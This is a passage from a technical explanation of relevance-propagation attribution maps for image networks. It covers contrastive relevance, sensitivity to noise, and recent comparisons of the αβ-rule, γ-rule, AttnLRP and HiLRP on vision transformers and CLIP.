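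For two classes, the analyst can get the same result in one pass by starting with positive relevance for one class and negative relevance for the other. In the two-node example, "cat" minus "dog" starts as (1, −1) and becomes (0.0024, −0.0024) after five layers. The common pattern (3/7, 4/7) disappears, and the signs show which input supports which class.

The remaining signal is so small that a little noise can change it by a large percentage. Suppose noise in the image changes the first row of every matrix from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.61, 0.39). The first input's ordinary score for "cat" rises 1.5%, from 0.430 to 0.436, while its contrastive score rises 18%, from 0.00243 to 0.00286. Rescaling the map makes the small scores visible but does not reduce their relative error.

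Sixt and colleagues agree that contrast makes maps more sensitive to the class, but argue that it doesn't remove the underlying convergence. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, for instance, introduces negative values only in the final layer, so they argue that adding more fully connected layers below it would make the map insensitive to the class again.

### Tests on transformers

A more recent paper, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), shows the trade-off in image transformers. It compared attribution methods on ViT-B/16, a standard image transformer, and the table shows some of its results. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map that the test found under small changes to the image. The removal score is the area under the output curve as the tester removes the highest-scoring pixels. Lower is better for both. The last column is the share of attribution on the object, where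 higher is better.

| Method | Sensitivity | Removal score | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.290 | 8.08 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 7.02 | 0.517 |
| AttnLRP | 0.456 | 6.43 | 0.644 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 0.300 | 6.64 | 0.644 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.166 | 6.97 | 0.509 |

The αβ-rule was the most stable method under small perturbations. It also kept the most structure when all the weights were randomised, with a rank correlation of 0.454 between the attribution magnitudes in the original and new maps. AttnLRP and the γ-rule were less stable than the αβ-rule but more faithful, and both were more stable than SmoothGrad. The ranking partly depends on the settings, because the researchers tuned most methods for localisation but kept the αβ-rule at fixed values.

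A correlation of 0.454 is well short of the near-identical maps that Sixt and colleagues found, so the αβ-rule's maps depended at least partly on this transformer's weights. The same experiment also compared the routes that relevance takes through the network, and these differed sharply as soon as the first layer had random weights, even where the maps remained similar. Much of the information about the weights was therefore present in the backward pass but was lost when the method added up the routes at each pixel.

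In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a propagation method can be stable and still depend on the weights. Their method freezes attention and uses the γ-rule, with γ = 0.25 in most models. They report that its maps pass the parameter randomisation test. On Swin-T, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, they shifted images by whole windows and compared the maps. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for HiLRP and 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

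They tested whether the relevance map changes with the output being explained, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For a photograph of a koala, the correct caption scored 0.33 and "a photo of a car" scored 0.20, and the correct caption put more positive relevance on the animal. However, relevance starts from the caption's score, so a higher score could put more relevance on the koala even if the map's pattern stayed the same. A stricter test would scale the maps to the same total and use captions for two objects in one photograph, as in the comparison of the cat and the dog.
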